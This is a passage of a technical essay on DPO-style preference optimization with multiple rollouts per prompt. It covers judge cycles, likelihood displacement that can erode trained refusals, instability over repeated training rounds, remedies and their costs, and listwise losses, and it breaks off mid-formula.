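Suppose a judge prefers A to B, B to C, and C to A. The three margins sum to zero, and the DPO loss is a convex function of the margin, so the total loss reaches its minimum of 3 log 2 ≈ 2.08 when all three margins are zero. DPO starts training with all three margins at zero. If the trainer sums the three pairs in one batch, each response is pushed up by one pair and down equally by another, so the three pairs produce no net gradient.

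If the trainer uses the pairs one at a time, the scores do move. For example, if the scores are free numbers starting at zero and the trainer takes a gradient step of size 1 on each pair in turn, the scores of A, B and C are 0.5, −0.5 and 0 after A–B. They are 0.5, 0.12 and −0.62 after B–C, and −0.25, 0.12 and 0.13 after C–A. The total loss has risen to 2.12, and A is last only because it lost the final comparison.

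A cycle among other comparisons also limits how far the scores can spread. Suppose a judge's six verdicts on four responses agree with the ranking A, B, C, D, except that D beats A. A and B now have two wins each, and C and D have one each. When every pair appears once, the DPO fit depends only on these counts, so A and B get the same score, and C and D share a score that is lower by log 3 ≈ 1.10. Without the reversed verdict, the fit would also separate A from B and C from D, and all six margins would grow without limit.

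### Separating the rankable part from the cyclic part

A set of comparisons can contain a cycle and still carry information about which responses are better overall. Let $s_{ij}$ be the log-odds that a grader prefers response $i$ to response $j$, with $s_{ii}=0$. Any table of such log-odds splits in exactly one way into

$$s_{ij}=(f_i-f_j)+c_{ij},\qquad f_i=\frac{1}{K}\sum_{j}s_{ij},\qquad \sum_j c_{ij}=0.$$

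The first part is a difference of scores, as in the Bradley-Terry model, where each response's score is its average log-odds against the group. The second part averages to zero for every response, so it favours none of them overall. *Transitivity Meets Cyclicity* (Huang, Li and colleagues, 2026) uses a continuous form of this result, taken from game theory.

For example, suppose the log-odds are 2 for A over B, 2 for B over C and 0.5 for C over A. Graders then choose A over B and B over C 88 per cent of the time each, and C over A 62 per cent of the time. The scores $f$ for A, B and C are 0.5, 0 and −0.5.

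| Comparison | Log-odds | Rankable part | Cyclic part |
|---|---|---|---|
| A over B | 2.0 | 0.5 | 1.5 |
| B over C | 2.0 | 0.5 | 1.5 |
| C over A | 0.5 | −1.0 | 1.5 |

DPO can represent a preference only as a difference between two scores. Trained on many such votes, it would learn score margins of about 0.36 for A over B and for B over C. These differ from 0.5 because DPO fits probabilities, not log-odds. It would predict that A beats B 59 per cent of the time, which is far below the true figure. It would also predict that A beats C 67 per cent of the time, although most graders prefer C.

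With eight responses, the 28 pairwise log-odds split into a rankable part with 7 dimensions and a cyclic part with 21. The cyclic part can be non-zero even when the majority preferences form a perfect ranking, as with the equal label-smoothing targets discussed earlier.

### How often judges produce cycles

Xu, Ruis and colleagues (2025) measured how often judges contradict themselves in *Investigating Non-Transitivity in LLM-as-a-Judge*. They took answers from three models to each AlpacaEval instruction and had a judge compare every pair. They showed the judge each pair in both orders and averaged the results. GPT-4-Turbo, a model from late 2023, gave intransitive verdicts on 4.0 per cent of instructions when the three models differed clearly in quality and on 8.5 per cent when they were similar.

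The weaker GPT-3.5-Turbo gave intransitive judgements in 21 to 23 per cent of cases, however far apart the models were. Random choices would produce cycles 25 per cent of the time, so on this measure it was hardly more consistent than chance.

Position bias, a tendency to favour an answer because of its place in the prompt, explains much of this intransitivity. For GPT-3.5-Turbo, reversing the order of the answers changed at least one of the three verdicts on more than 96 per cent of instructions. Intransitive verdicts were much more common on these instructions than on those where the order made no difference. But GPT-4-Turbo still produced some cycles when the order had no effect, which Xu and colleagues attribute to the judge's shifting criteria for comparing answers of similar quality.

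The remedies had mixed effects. Averaging over both presentation orders reduced GPT-4-Turbo's intransitivity by 17 to 44 per cent compared with choosing one order at random, but slightly increased it for GPT-3.5-Turbo. Giving the judge a checklist helped slightly. Asking it to reason step by step reduced position bias but led to more intransitive verdicts. Allowing it to declare a tie also led to more intransitive verdicts.

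Ties can make verdicts look inconsistent even when the judge applies one stable standard. Under the Rao-Kupper model with the earlier threshold, a tie is the most likely verdict at a margin of 0.7, and a win is the most likely at 1.4. If A is 0.7 above B and B is 0.7 above C, a judge could call A and B equal, call B and C equal, and still prefer A to C.

These rates are per group of three responses, and the number of groups grows quickly with K. Eight responses contain 56 groups of three, so at rates of 4.0 to 8.5 per cent, a prompt would have between two and five cyclic groups on average, though they would probably cluster on a minority of prompts. Rollouts from a single model tend to be close in quality, which suggests a rate near the upper end of the range.

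Two other studies used data closer to DPO's. Tripathi and colleagues found intransitive verdicts on 10.8 per cent of UltraFeedback samples with Llama-3-8B as the judge and 7.6 per cent with Llama-3-70B. *Back to Blackwell* (Zhang, Yu and colleagues, 2026) used the newer Qwen3-14B to compare several responses from the same model, Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, on each of 100 prompts. Cycles were frequent once the groups of responses were large enough. Judging each item of a checklist separately reduced but did not eliminate them.

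A developer can rule out cycles by asking the judge to rank all the responses directly in one list. Wang and colleagues found that GPT-4o's direct rankings agreed with human preferences on 86.8 per cent of pairs from MT-Bench, about as often as its pairwise verdicts. However, direct ranking showed stronger position bias than the other methods they tried for ranking a whole list. Like sorted reward-model scores, a ranked list also doesn't show which responses are nearly tied.

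If a developer uses pairwise verdicts, the result depends on how they combine the judge's outputs for both orders of the responses. When the verdict flips, combining the final answers produces a tie, even if the judge was confident in one order and nearly indifferent in the other. Wang and colleagues instead averaged the judge's probabilities over both orders before choosing a verdict. With Llama-3.1-8B and a tie option, this raised accuracy on RewardBench from 56.7 to 73.1 per cent.

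### Removing cycles from the data

*ELSPR*, by Yu, Liu and colleagues (2025), treats cycles as faulty data. It draws an arrow from the loser to the winner of each comparison, or arrows both ways if the verdict changes with the order in which the responses are presented. It then finds the *strongly connected components*, the largest sets of responses in which a path of arrows leads from any response to any other. All cycles lie inside these components, and the order between components is consistent. Within each component, the method ranks the responses by number of wins, counts equal totals as ties, and keeps only the original verdicts that agree with the new order. This leaves about 80 per cent of the data.

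In the earlier example where D beats A, all four responses form one component. The method ranks A and B equally, above C and D, which is the order DPO would learn from the unfiltered verdicts. It keeps A–C, B–C and B–D and drops the other three pairs. If the reversed verdict was the only mistake, the filter drops two correct labels along with the wrong one. The remaining pairs are consistent, so DPO can again widen their margins without limit. The filter would therefore change the strength of the preferences DPO learns more than their order.

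Yu and colleagues report that 67.96 per cent of responses were non-transitive with Qwen2.5-Max as the judge. This figure is not comparable with the rates from Xu and colleagues because it counts every response in a component that contains a cycle, in groups of at least seven responses. Verdicts that flip when the responses are shown in a different order can also join responses into a component. For example, if A beats B and both tie with C, all three count as non-transitive, although a judge that declares a tie whenever the difference in quality falls below a threshold could easily give those verdicts.

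They used the filtered data to train judges and did not test it with DPO. Filtering reduced the share of non-transitive responses from 64.28 to 50.50 per cent, but the judges' agreement with human annotators rose by only 0.6 percentage points. This suggests that most of the cycles involved responses that were hard to rank anyway.

### Noise to remove or preferences to model

Judges produce cycles most often when responses are close in quality, and many cycles depend on the order of presentation, which supports treating them as noise. But consistent preferences can also combine into a cycle. Suppose a rubric has three criteria, which rank three responses from best to worst as A, B, C; B, C, A; and C, A, B. A beats B on two criteria, B beats C on two, and C beats A on two. The same happens if three people with these rankings vote on each pair. Zhang and colleagues distinguish this source of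 cycles from inconsistency on a single criterion, and note that either can leave no response that beats all the others.

When comparisons conflict, game theory suggests aiming for a mixture of responses that performs as well as possible against its strongest opponent. If A always beats B, B always beats C and C always beats A, this means producing each response a third of the time. DPO instead gives the three responses equal scores, which keeps the reference policy's proportions. If the reference policy produces A 80 per cent of the time and B and C 10 per cent each, so does the trained model. A model that always answered C would then win 85 per cent of comparisons against it, counting identical answers as half a win.

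Zhang and colleagues extend this goal to several criteria with a method called PROSPER. Let $P_k(\pi\succ y')$ be the probability that the judge prefers the model's response to $y'$ on criterion $k$. For each prompt, the method maximizes

$$\min_k\;-\tau\log\mathbb{E}_{y'\sim\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}}\big[\exp\big(-P_k(\pi\succ y')/\tau\big)\big].$$

The expression inside the minimum is a soft worst case over reference responses. It gives extra weight to the responses that the model tends to lose to, and $\tau > 0$ controls how much. This weighting comes from the same exponential formula as the DPO solution, applied to an imagined opponent that a KL penalty keeps near the reference policy. The minimum then selects the criterion on which the model is weakest.

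They trained Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct on prompts with checklists and compared PROSPER with two simplified versions and with RLCF, which combines separate checklist scores into one reward. The table gives win rates as percentages.

| Method | Arena-Hard | AlpacaEval, corrected for length |
|---|---|---|
| Starting model | 42.4 | 25.3 |
| RLCF | 42.5 | 17.2 |
| One overall verdict, adaptive opponent | 44.2 | 38.2 |
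| Separate criteria, fixed opponent | 47.6 | 33.6 |
| PROSPER | 49.2 | 37.6 |

The large gain over RLCF does not show that handling cycles helps, because RLCF also differs in having its judge score responses individually instead of in pairs. The comparison between PROSPER and its fixed-opponent version is more informative. Against a fixed opponent, each response has a single win rate on each criterion, so cycles cannot affect the result. Letting the opponent adapt added 1.6 points on Arena-Hard and 4.0 on AlpacaEval. This is some evidence for the game-theoretic approach, although an adaptive opponent could also help for reasons unrelated to cycles.

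Huang and colleagues model cycles directly. Their preference model gives each response a score $r$ and a vector $v$, and the log-odds that $y_1$ beats $y_2$ are

$$r(y_1)-r(y_2)+v_1^{\top}Wv_2,$$

where $W$ is a matrix that makes the last term change sign when the responses swap places. Three unit vectors spaced 120 degrees apart in a plane, for example, produce a cycle of equal strength in all three comparisons. An earlier model used only the vector term. Huang and colleagues prove that at any fixed vector length, some cycles leave no room for a further response that beats every member. Adding the score removes this limit.

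The first test used artificial data, in which three UltraFeedback responses formed a cycle and a fourth beat them all. The model learned both patterns, and did so faster than the vector-only model. This shows that the model can represent cycles, but not that real data contain enough of them to matter.

On RewardBench 2, which contains ordinary preferences, the gains were small. With Gemma-2B-it, accuracy was 57.6 per cent, against 55.9 for a Bradley-Terry model and 56.4 for the better vector-only model. With Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, it was 71.0, against 70.1 for Bradley-Terry. Huang and colleagues emphasize the benchmark's ties section, where accuracy with Llama rose from 73.5 to 74.5 per cent. The scores in that section are all multiples of 1/102, so this gain may be one test item.

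The trained model also did not separate the two parts cleanly. The vectors should average to zero, but in one model that Huang and colleagues checked, they averaged (0.13, −0.51). When the average is not zero, the vector term can act partly as a second score, so some of the improvement may come from extra capacity for ordinary rankings.

The gains were larger when they used the preference model to train a language model. Their method, DSPPO, extends self-play preference optimization (SPPO), which repeatedly samples responses from the current model and raises the probability of those that tend to beat the rest. With a preference model built on Gemma-2B-it, DSPPO won 46.8 per cent of comparisons on Arena-Hard, against 40.9 per cent for SPPO with a Bradley-Terry model.

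However, DSPPO gives less weight to the cyclic part early in training. In round $t$, the main experiments multiply the rankable part by $1+1/\sqrt{t}$ and the cyclic part by $1-1/\sqrt{t}$. The cyclic part has no weight in the first round, and by the third and final round its weight is 0.42, compared with 1.58 for the rankable part. The best results came mostly from optimizing a ranking, with a limited correction for cycles.

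In each round, even SPPO scores each response with a single number, its average probability of beating the other sampled responses. The method can respond to cycles because it recomputes this average as the model changes. In the earlier example, C beats the model's usual answer A, so C's average starts at 85 per cent and falls as the model gives C more often. A developer with pairwise verdicts could similarly build a DPO dataset by ranking each prompt's rollouts by the share of comparisons they win and leaving out pairs with equal shares. The resulting pairs would contain no cycles, but the ranking would stay fixed unless the developer sampled and judged new rollouts during training.

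## What instability means and what causes it

Liu and colleagues' third claim is that training on separate pairs can make optimization unstable. They report how much results vary between random seeds, but they don't track gradients, margins or the probability of the preferred response during training. "Unstable" could refer to at least six measurable symptoms, and sampling many rollouts per prompt affects each one differently.

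| Symptom | What to record | Effect of many rollouts per prompt |
|---|---|---|
| Unbounded margins | Margins on training pairs | Not a cause, since one pair is enough |
| Likelihood displacement | Log-probability of the best response | More near-identical pairs, but also more distinct ones |
| Noisy gradients | Variation between batches | Less noise if the trainer groups pairs, more if batches cover few prompts |
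| Decline after a peak | Quality of sampled responses during training | Indirect, through the number of pairs per prompt |
| Spread between seeds | Results of repeated runs | Unclear |
| Oscillation or collapse over rounds | Response probabilities in each round | Depends on which model supplies the rollouts, not on K |

### Margins that grow without limit

Even a single pair with a single label can make the margin grow forever, because the DPO loss on a margin $m$, $\log(1+e^{-m})$, has a slope that never reaches zero, so each step widens the margin. The growth slows over time. If the two scores can move freely, ten times as many steps add only about 2.3 to the margin. But each score is a log-ratio multiplied by β, so the underlying probabilities can still change a lot. At a margin of 5, the two log-ratios differ by 50 when β is 0.1 and by 2,500 when β is 0.002.

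The margin grows without limit because the label is noiseless, meaning that graders always choose the same response as the winner. If they chose it only 99 per cent of the time, the loss would be lowest at a finite margin of 4.60. Fisch and colleagues proved that margins diverge for every value of β when no response appears in more than one pair and each response has its own parameter. In their analysis, β can slow the approach to this degenerate solution but cannot change the solution.

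Pairs from a ranking share responses, but no finite margins minimize their loss either, because scaling up any correctly ordered scores lowers the loss on every pair. *Beyond Binary Preferences* (2026) makes this argument for feedback on an ordered scale and notes that it applies equally to DPO.

Listwise losses have the same property. Liu and colleagues acknowledge that the GraphDPO loss approaches zero only if the gaps between scores grow without bound. They rely on a KL penalty to keep the gaps finite, but the penalty's weight decays to zero over training.

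The number of rollouts can change how fast margins grow. With eight responses whose scores can move independently, the first step on the summed all-pairs loss widens the gap between the best and worst responses seven times as fast as a step on that pair alone. If the trainer averages over the 28 pairs instead, the gap widens a quarter as fast as it would with that pair alone. In practice the difference is often smaller, because optimizers such as AdamW divide each step by the recent size of the gradient, which mostly cancels a constant factor.

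### How the winner's probability can fall

In likelihood displacement, the preferred response becomes less probable during DPO training even as its margin over the rejected response grows. This can happen because the loss depends only on the margin. In the setting that Fisch and colleagues analysed, a model minimizes the loss by giving every rejected response zero probability and every preferred response any probability above zero, so nearly all the probability can go to responses that nobody graded.

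The gradients show when training moves in this direction. Let $g_w$ and $g_l$ be the gradients of the winner's and loser's log-probabilities with respect to the model's parameters. One small gradient step on the pair changes the two log-probabilities in proportion to

$$\Delta\log\pi_\theta(y_w\mid x)\propto\|g_w\|^2-g_w\cdot g_l,\qquad
\Delta\log\pi_\theta(y_l\mid x)\propto g_w\cdot g_l-\|g_l\|^2.$$

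The difference between the two changes is $\|g_w-g_l\|^2$, so the margin never shrinks. The winner's probability still falls if $g_w\cdot g_l$ exceeds $\|g_w\|^2$, which requires the gradients to point in similar directions and the loser's to be longer. In the following example, the winner's gradient has length 1 and the loser's has length 1.5.

| Cosine between the gradients | Change for the winner | Change for the loser | Change in the gap |
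|---|---|---|---|
| 0.3 | +0.55 | −1.80 | +2.35 |
| 0.9 | −0.35 | −0.90 | +0.55 |

*Stable Preference Optimization* (2025) derives the corresponding condition for the losing response. It also finds that where the lost probability goes depends on how probable the other responses already are and how similar their gradients are.

Responses that share most of their text tend to have similar gradients. Suppose two solutions to a mathematics problem are identical for 200 tokens, and then one contains an arithmetic error. The shared opening cancels out of the margin because both log-probabilities contain the same terms. After the error, the two solutions still use many of the same words in nearly the same context, so lowering the probability of the loser's remaining tokens tends to lower the probability of the winner's as well. *Understanding the Impact of Sampling Quality in Direct Preference Optimization*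 (2025) demonstrates this kind of spillover for the winner, with one training step on a pair also raising the probability of lightly edited copies of the winner while hardly changing that of unrelated responses.

Rollouts from one model often share an opening, a method and a style, so similar pairs are common. Sampling more rollouts makes it easier to find a clear contrast. If a model refuses a harmful request 90 per cent of the time, there is an 18 per cent chance that two rollouts include both a refusal and a compliant answer, and a 57 per cent chance that eight do. But if seven of the eight are refusals and a reward model ranks them all, 21 of the 28 pairs compare one refusal with another. Dropping those pairs leaves seven with a clear difference.

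Switching to a listwise loss does not remove the problem. The Plackett-Luce and GraphDPO losses also depend only on differences between scores, so they stay the same if all K scores fall by the same amount.

### When training to refuse reduces refusals

*Unintentional Unalignment* (Razin, Malladi and colleagues, 2024) showed that displacement can reverse the intended effect of training, even when a model is trained on a single prompt with two one-token answers. Training Llama-3-8B to prefer "Yes" to "No" lowered the probability of "Yes" from 0.99 to as low as 0.03, averaged over ten runs. Variants such as "yes" gained probability, which is harmless. But training OLMo-1B, a small open model, to prefer "No" to "Never" lowered the probability of "No" from 0.85 to 0.01 and raised the probability of "Yes".

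In their geometric explanation, training moves the model along the difference between the vectors that represent the two answers. When the answers mean nearly the same thing, their shared meaning largely cancels out of that difference, so the model can move towards an unrelated or opposite answer.

For longer responses, Razin and colleagues introduced the *centered hidden embedding similarity* (CHES) score. Let $H_w$ be the sum of the model's internal vectors at each position where it predicts a token of the winner, and let $H_l$ be the same sum for the loser. The score is

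$$\mathrm{CHES}=H_w\cdot H_l-\|H_w\|^2.$$

This has the same form as the condition for a falling winner, with internal vectors in place of gradients. To test it, they trained separately on sets of 512 UltraFeedback pairs at five levels of the score. In every model they tested, higher-scoring sets produced larger falls in the winners' log-probability, while low-scoring sets raised it. Edit distance, which counts the changes needed to turn one text into the other, did not predict displacement. Shared text is therefore an incomplete explanation, because displacement depends on how similar the responses are inside the model. High-scoring pairs also tended to have a longer loser.

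Razin and colleagues then used DPO to train Gemma-2B-IT and Llama-3-8B-Instruct to refuse unsafe prompts from the SORRY-Bench dataset. Each model wrote two responses to each prompt, and a judge labelled each response as a refusal or not. Refusals were preferred to non-refusals, and a reward model broke ties. For more than 70 per cent of the prompts, both responses were refusals. After training, the refusal rate on the training prompts fell from 80.5 to 54.8 per cent for Gemma and from 74.4 to 33.4 per cent for Llama, with similar falls on held-out prompts. Breaking the ties at random gave similar results.

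This happened with only two rollouts per prompt, so a large K was not the cause. The forced ties were a large part of the problem, and forcing ties in larger groups would produce many more such pairs. The models were small and trained only on refusal data, so the size of the drop may not generalize to larger models or to training on a mix of many kinds of data.

Later work supports the general finding and examines the mechanism. *A Zeroth-Order Paradigm for LLM Preference Alignment* (2026) notes that several explanations point to similarity between the winner and the loser, though researchers measure it differently. It also cites reports that DPO tends to harm performance in mathematics and reasoning, where only a few responses are correct, so displaced probability is likely to go to wrong ones. *Normalized Rewards for Preference Optimization* (2026) traces a significant part of the fall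 in the winners' likelihood to a few outlier tokens. With an added regularization term, that likelihood stayed about the same throughout DPO training.

### Noise, late decline and differences between runs

Gradient noise depends mainly on how a trainer groups pairs into batches. Putting all of a prompt's pairs into one update removes the noise from drawing them separately, but a trainer can lose this advantage by measuring batch size in pairs. A batch of 56 pairs might cover 56 prompts with one pair each, or only two prompts with 28 pairs each. With two prompts, the noise from differences between prompts has a standard deviation about five times as large. This extra noise comes from having too few prompts in each batch, though it can be mistaken for a fault of all-pairs DPO.

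A model's quality can also peak during training and then decline. The loss keeps rewarding wider margins even after the model ranks a pair's responses correctly, which moves the model further from the reference policy. This happens with ordinary pairs too. In the earlier Pythia experiment, ranking accuracy kept rising while the win rate fell. *Displacement-Resistant Extensions of DPO with Nonconvex f-Divergences* (2026) replaces the KL divergence in DPO's derivation with a different measure of distance. The resulting loss was competitive with DPO on standard benchmarks, reduced displacement and was substantially more robust to this decline. The main test used one model and one dataset, and the theory gives a necessary but not sufficient condition for preventing displacement.

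The number of pairs per prompt matters when the model cannot fit every preference. *Why DPO is a Misspecified Estimator and How to Fix It* (2025) proves that DPO then finds the reward function closest to the true one that the model can represent, with each pair weighted by how often it appears in the data. The trained model can reverse some preferences or even earn less reward than the starting model.

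For example, suppose a model can raise the margin on one problem only by lowering it equally on another. With eight rollouts each, the first problem has four correct answers and gives 16 pairs, while the second has one correct answer and gives 7. If the first margin is $t$ and the second is $-t$, the summed loss is

$$16\log(1+e^{-t})+7\log(1+e^{t}),$$

which is lowest at $t=\log(16/7)\approx0.83$. The second problem's correct answer then scores below its wrong answers, purely because the first problem supplied more pairs. Averaging the loss within each prompt would leave both margins at zero. Multi-rollout data can therefore change what DPO learns, but the cause is the weighting of prompts.

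Results can also vary widely between runs without any ranked groups. Çağatan and Akgün (2025), in *Failure Modes of Maximum Entropy RLHF*, tried to train DPO baselines on Anthropic-HH, a dataset of ordinary preference pairs. DPO failed to beat the supervised starting model, its results varied widely between runs, and they dropped the dataset from their study. The variation between seeds in *Beyond Pairs* doesn't isolate the effect of redundant pairs, because its DPO baseline used only one pair per prompt.

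### Repeated rounds of sampling and training

Developers often repeat the process by sampling from the newly trained model, grading the responses and training again. Chen, He and colleagues (2026) study this loop in *How Sampling Shapes LLM Alignment*. They focus mainly on IPO, the variant of DPO with a fixed target margin, and report the same qualitative behaviour for DPO.

Their analysis starts with a single round. Let $P_{ij}$ be the probability that graders prefer response $i$ to response $j$, and let $\mu_j$ be the probability of sampling response $j$ for a comparison. IPO's solution is

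$$\log\frac{\pi^*_i}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref},i}}=b\sum_j\mu_jP_{ij}+\text{constant}.$$

A larger $b$ lets the model move further from the reference policy, whereas a larger β in DPO keeps it closer. The sum is the response's average win rate against the sampled responses, and responses with the highest averages gain the most.

The choice of samples can therefore change which response ranks first. Suppose A beats B and C 55 per cent of the time each, and B beats C 95 per cent of the time. If all three are equally likely to be sampled, and a response counts as beating itself half the time, the average win rate is 53 per cent for A and 63 per cent for B. B gains more, although most graders prefer A to B. If the sampler instead produces A and B 45 per cent of the time each and C 10 per cent, A's average is slightly higher than B's. Chen, He and colleagues prove that no fixed sampling distribution avoids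 such errors for every set of preferences.

The errors disappear if preferences are *strongly transitive*, meaning that when A ranks above B and B above C, graders favour A over C at least as strongly as they favour A over B or B over C. Bradley-Terry preferences have this property. When it holds, sampling doesn't change the order of the responses, but drawing more of the better ones can widen the gaps between them.

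This result does not depend on K. Using all the pairs from eight independent rollouts gives the same mix of comparisons as sampling two at a time. Selecting pairs after grading, as best-versus-worst DPO does, changes the mix.

Repeated training also depends on α, the weight of the current model in the next round's reference policy, and λ, the share of samples that come from the current model. The rest of the reference policy and the other samples come from fixed sources.

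If preferences form a cycle, the model can chase it forever. When it mostly produces A, the response that beats A gains in the next round, and then the response that beats that one gains. For three responses that each beat the next with probability $1/2+a$, the balanced solution is unstable if

$$\alpha^2+\frac{a^2b^2\lambda^2}{3}>1.$$

When $a=0.2$ and all samples come from the current model, a fixed reference policy leads to oscillation if $b$ exceeds about 8.7. If $\alpha=0.9$, the threshold drops to about 3.8. If the reference policy is always the latest model, any such cycle causes oscillation.

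Consistent preferences can instead make the model collapse onto one response. If preferences are strictly strongly transitive and each round uses the latest model as its reference, the advantages add up across rounds. With $b=5$, a steady lead of 0.1 in average win rate adds 0.5 to a response's log-odds each round, or 10 after 20 rounds. A fixed component in the reference policy prevents complete collapse, but the model still becomes very concentrated if $b\lambda/(1-\alpha)$ is large.

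Chen, He and colleagues checked these predictions by simulation. They took groups of four responses from HelpSteer, a dataset that rates responses on several attributes, and built a preference table for each group by choosing a random attribute for each comparison. The final set had 118 cyclic tables and 4,924 strongly transitive ones. In simulations of 3,000 rounds, raising α or the product $b\lambda$ increased oscillation on the cyclic tables and concentration on the strongly transitive ones. They did not train a language model, and the random choice of attributes could itself produce cycles.

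GraphDPO samples from the current model and keeps the reference policy fixed, so α is 0 and λ is 1. Its verifiers cannot produce cycles, so concentration is the more relevant risk. The theory is only a rough guide here because it assumes that each round trains to the optimum, while GraphDPO samples new rollouts after much smaller updates.

### Which failures threaten safety training

Displacement is the clearest danger to trained refusals, because the loss and the margins can look normal while the model becomes more likely to comply. A developer can detect it by tracking the log-probability of the best response and the refusal rate on separate prompts.

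Safety behaviour can also erode because the data contain no pairs that protect it. If all eight rollouts refuse a request and the grader marks them as tied, the prompt contributes nothing to the loss. Updates from other prompts can still weaken the refusal through the shared parameters, and nothing in the pairwise loss counteracts this. Unequal pair counts add to the risk, because a request that the model nearly always refuses supplies few pairs.

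Oscillation could make a safety behaviour come and go between rounds, so a test of one version would be weak evidence about the next. Collapse could make the model keep giving a response that the grader overrates. It would also make later rollouts more alike, leaving fewer useful comparisons.

Noisy gradients and variation between seeds mostly waste compute, since a developer can use larger batches or repeat the run. They become a safety problem if the developer picks the most helpful run without checking refusals. Wide margins do little harm on their own, but training that keeps widening them gives displacement more time to develop.

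### Remedies and their costs

Averaging the loss within each prompt stops prompts with many pairs from dominating and takes almost no extra compute, but it gives long rankings too little weight. It does not stop displacement or unbounded margins.

*Label smoothing* gives each margin a finite target but compresses the scores, as described earlier. How much it restrains the model depends on β. With 10 per cent smoothing, the target margin of 2.20 corresponds to a log-ratio difference of 4.4 when β is 0.5, but 1,100 when β is 0.002. At the lower value, smoothing hardly restrains the model. Label smoothing also does not prevent the winner's own probability from falling.

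*A likelihood term on the winner* adds a penalty when the winner's probability drops. In the refusal experiment, Razin and colleagues found that such a term prevented the fall in refusal rates. However, it adds another weight to tune and pushes the model to imitate the winner even when both answers are poor. With all-pairs DPO, adding the term to every pair would also reward mediocre responses. If four responses were ranked A to D, A would receive the term three times, B twice and C once, so it makes more sense to apply it only to the top response or to verified answers.

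*Dropping near-identical pairs* raised refusal rates more than the likelihood term did in the same experiment. Razin and colleagues kept only the 5 per cent of pairs with the lowest length-adjusted CHES scores. Computing the scores takes one forward pass over the data. The larger drawback is the lost data, since refusal rates fell again when they kept more than about 15 per cent of the pairs. In mathematics, this filter could remove the pairs that isolate a single mistake. With a verifier or a refusal judge, leaving out ties is a first step that takes less computation, but it doesn't fully replace the filter because a correct and an incorrect solution can still be very similar.

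Fisch and colleagues' pessimistic DPO uses a KL penalty that averages over the reference policy's responses, which discourages the model from abandoning any response that the reference policy often gives. If the rollouts came from the reference policy, a trainer can estimate this penalty without new sampling by adding a likelihood term for all K responses. The added term protects refusals even when all eight rollouts are tied, but it also supports the bad responses in the group and slows the change that training is meant to produce.

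## Losses that use the whole group of responses

Losses that use a whole group of responses differ mainly in how strongly they raise or lower each response's score. Most of them depend on the model only through these scores, so the derivatives of the loss with respect to each score describe a training step. A derivative is negative when training raises that response's score. If a loss depends only on differences between scores, the derivatives for a prompt add up to zero.

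### Plackett-Luce DPO

Putting scores in place of rewards in the Plackett-Luce probability and taking the negative logarithm gives, for responses numbered from best to worst,

$$\mathcal{L}_{\mathrm{PL}}=\sum_{k=1}^{K}\Big[\log\sum_{j=k}^{K}e^{s_j}-s_k\Big].$$

Each term is an ordinary classification loss for one choice, in which response $k$ should win against everything ranked below it. Let $p_k(i)=e^{s_i}/\sum_{j\ge k}e^{s_j}$ be the probability that choice $k$ selects response $i$. Response $i$ takes part in choices 1 to $i$ and is the right answer only in the last of them, so

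$$\frac{\partial\mathcal{L}_{\mathrm{PL}}}{\partial s_i}=-1+\sum_{k=1}^{i}p_k(i).$$

When the scores are equal, $p_k(i)$ is one divided by the number of responses left. With K = 4, the derivative for A is −1 + 1/4 = −0.75. Each later derivative is the previous one plus a new term, which is 1/3 for B, 1/2 for C and 1 for D.

| Loss at equal scores | A | B | C | D |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plackett-Luce | −0.75 | −0.42 | 0.08 | 1.08 |
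| All pairs | −1.5 | −0.5 | 0.5 | 1.5 |

All-pairs DPO spaces the four pushes evenly, while the Plackett-Luce loss puts most of the downward push on D and almost none on C. With K = 8, the Plackett-Luce loss at first raises the fifth response (derivative −0.12), while all-pairs DPO lowers it (0.5). The order of the last two responses also affects the Plackett-Luce loss more than the order of the first two. Swapping C and D changes each of their derivatives by 1, while swapping A and B changes theirs by 0.33. This is a drawback when the grader ranks two very bad answers almost at random.

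The losses differ more when the responses have different scores. Suppose the best of eight responses and six others score 0, and one bad response scores 3. In the first Plackett-Luce choice, the bad response receives 77 per cent of the downward push, because the softmax divides a fixed total among the losers in proportion to their current weights. Across the seven pairs that contain the winner, it receives 24 per cent. Concentrating the push on the highest-scoring loser is useful if that response really is wrong.

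If either the Plackett-Luce loss or the all-pairs loss goes to zero, so does the other. For one winner $w$ with losers $j$, write $a_j=e^{s_j-s_w}$. The Plackett-Luce term is $\log(1+\sum_j a_j)$, and the pairs contribute $\sum_j\log(1+a_j)$, which is at least as large. Each single pair contributes no more than the whole Plackett-Luce term. Summed over a ranking of K responses, the all-pairs loss therefore lies between one and K−1 times the Plackett-Luce loss. Both losses reward the same orderings, but they correct different errors first.

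### Pairs weighted by rank and grade

Liu, Qin and colleagues (2025), in *LiPO*, treat preference training as a problem from search-engine research, where a model learns to rank a list. Their preferred loss, LiPO-λ, keeps the pairs but gives each one its own weight:

$$\mathcal{L}=\sum_{i\succ j}w_{ij}\log\big(1+e^{s_j-s_i}\big).$$

The usual weight in that field is the change in NDCG if the two responses swapped places in the model's current order. Up to a constant, it is

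$$w_{ij}=|G_i-G_j|\cdot\left|\frac{1}{\log_2(1+\tau_i)}-\frac{1}{\log_2(1+\tau_j)}\right|,$$

where $G$ is a gain that increases with the grade and $\tau$ is the response's present rank by score. The gradient has the all-pairs form with each pair multiplied by its weight, which the trainer treats as a constant.

If A to D have gains of 3, 2, 1 and 0, and their scores are nearly equal but already in the right order, the pair A–D has about 25 times the weight of C–D. The derivatives for A to D are then −1.54, −0.08, 0.53 and 1.09, so training mostly raises the score of the best response and hardly changes that of the second. If the scores were nearly equal but in reverse order, the derivative for A would be −1.09. In DPO, all scores are exactly zero at the start, so the first step depends on how the software breaks ties.

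These weights need grades, which a human ranking alone does not provide, but they let the loss ignore near-ties and give heavy weight to large differences in quality. Liu and colleagues group LiPO with the methods that assume a strict order, but a tied pair has zero weight and drops out of the loss.

### Contrasting two sets

A pass-or-fail verifier produces two sets instead of a ranking. Let $A$ be the sum of $e^{s}$ over the correct responses and $B$ the sum over the wrong ones. The most direct loss for contrasting the two sets is $-\log\big(A/(A+B)\big)$, the negative log-probability of choosing any correct response when each response is chosen with probability proportional to $e^{s}$. Multi-Preference Optimization (MPO, 2024) extends the Bradley-Terry model to sets in this way and adds weights for individual responses.

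The weakness of the unweighted contrast is that one good response can satisfy it. The loss divides the upward push among the correct responses in proportion to their current weight. If one of three correct answers scores 3 above the other two, it receives 91 per cent of the push, and the other two scores barely rise.

Zhu, Steck and colleagues (2026), in *Mult-DPO*, start from a stricter event, in which every correct response outranks every wrong one. Plackett-Luce gives this event an exact probability, but computing it means adding up all $m!$ orders of the $m$ correct responses, or $2^m$ terms in a rearranged form. They replace it with the probability that $m$ independent draws from the group produce each correct response exactly once. Apart from a constant, the loss becomes

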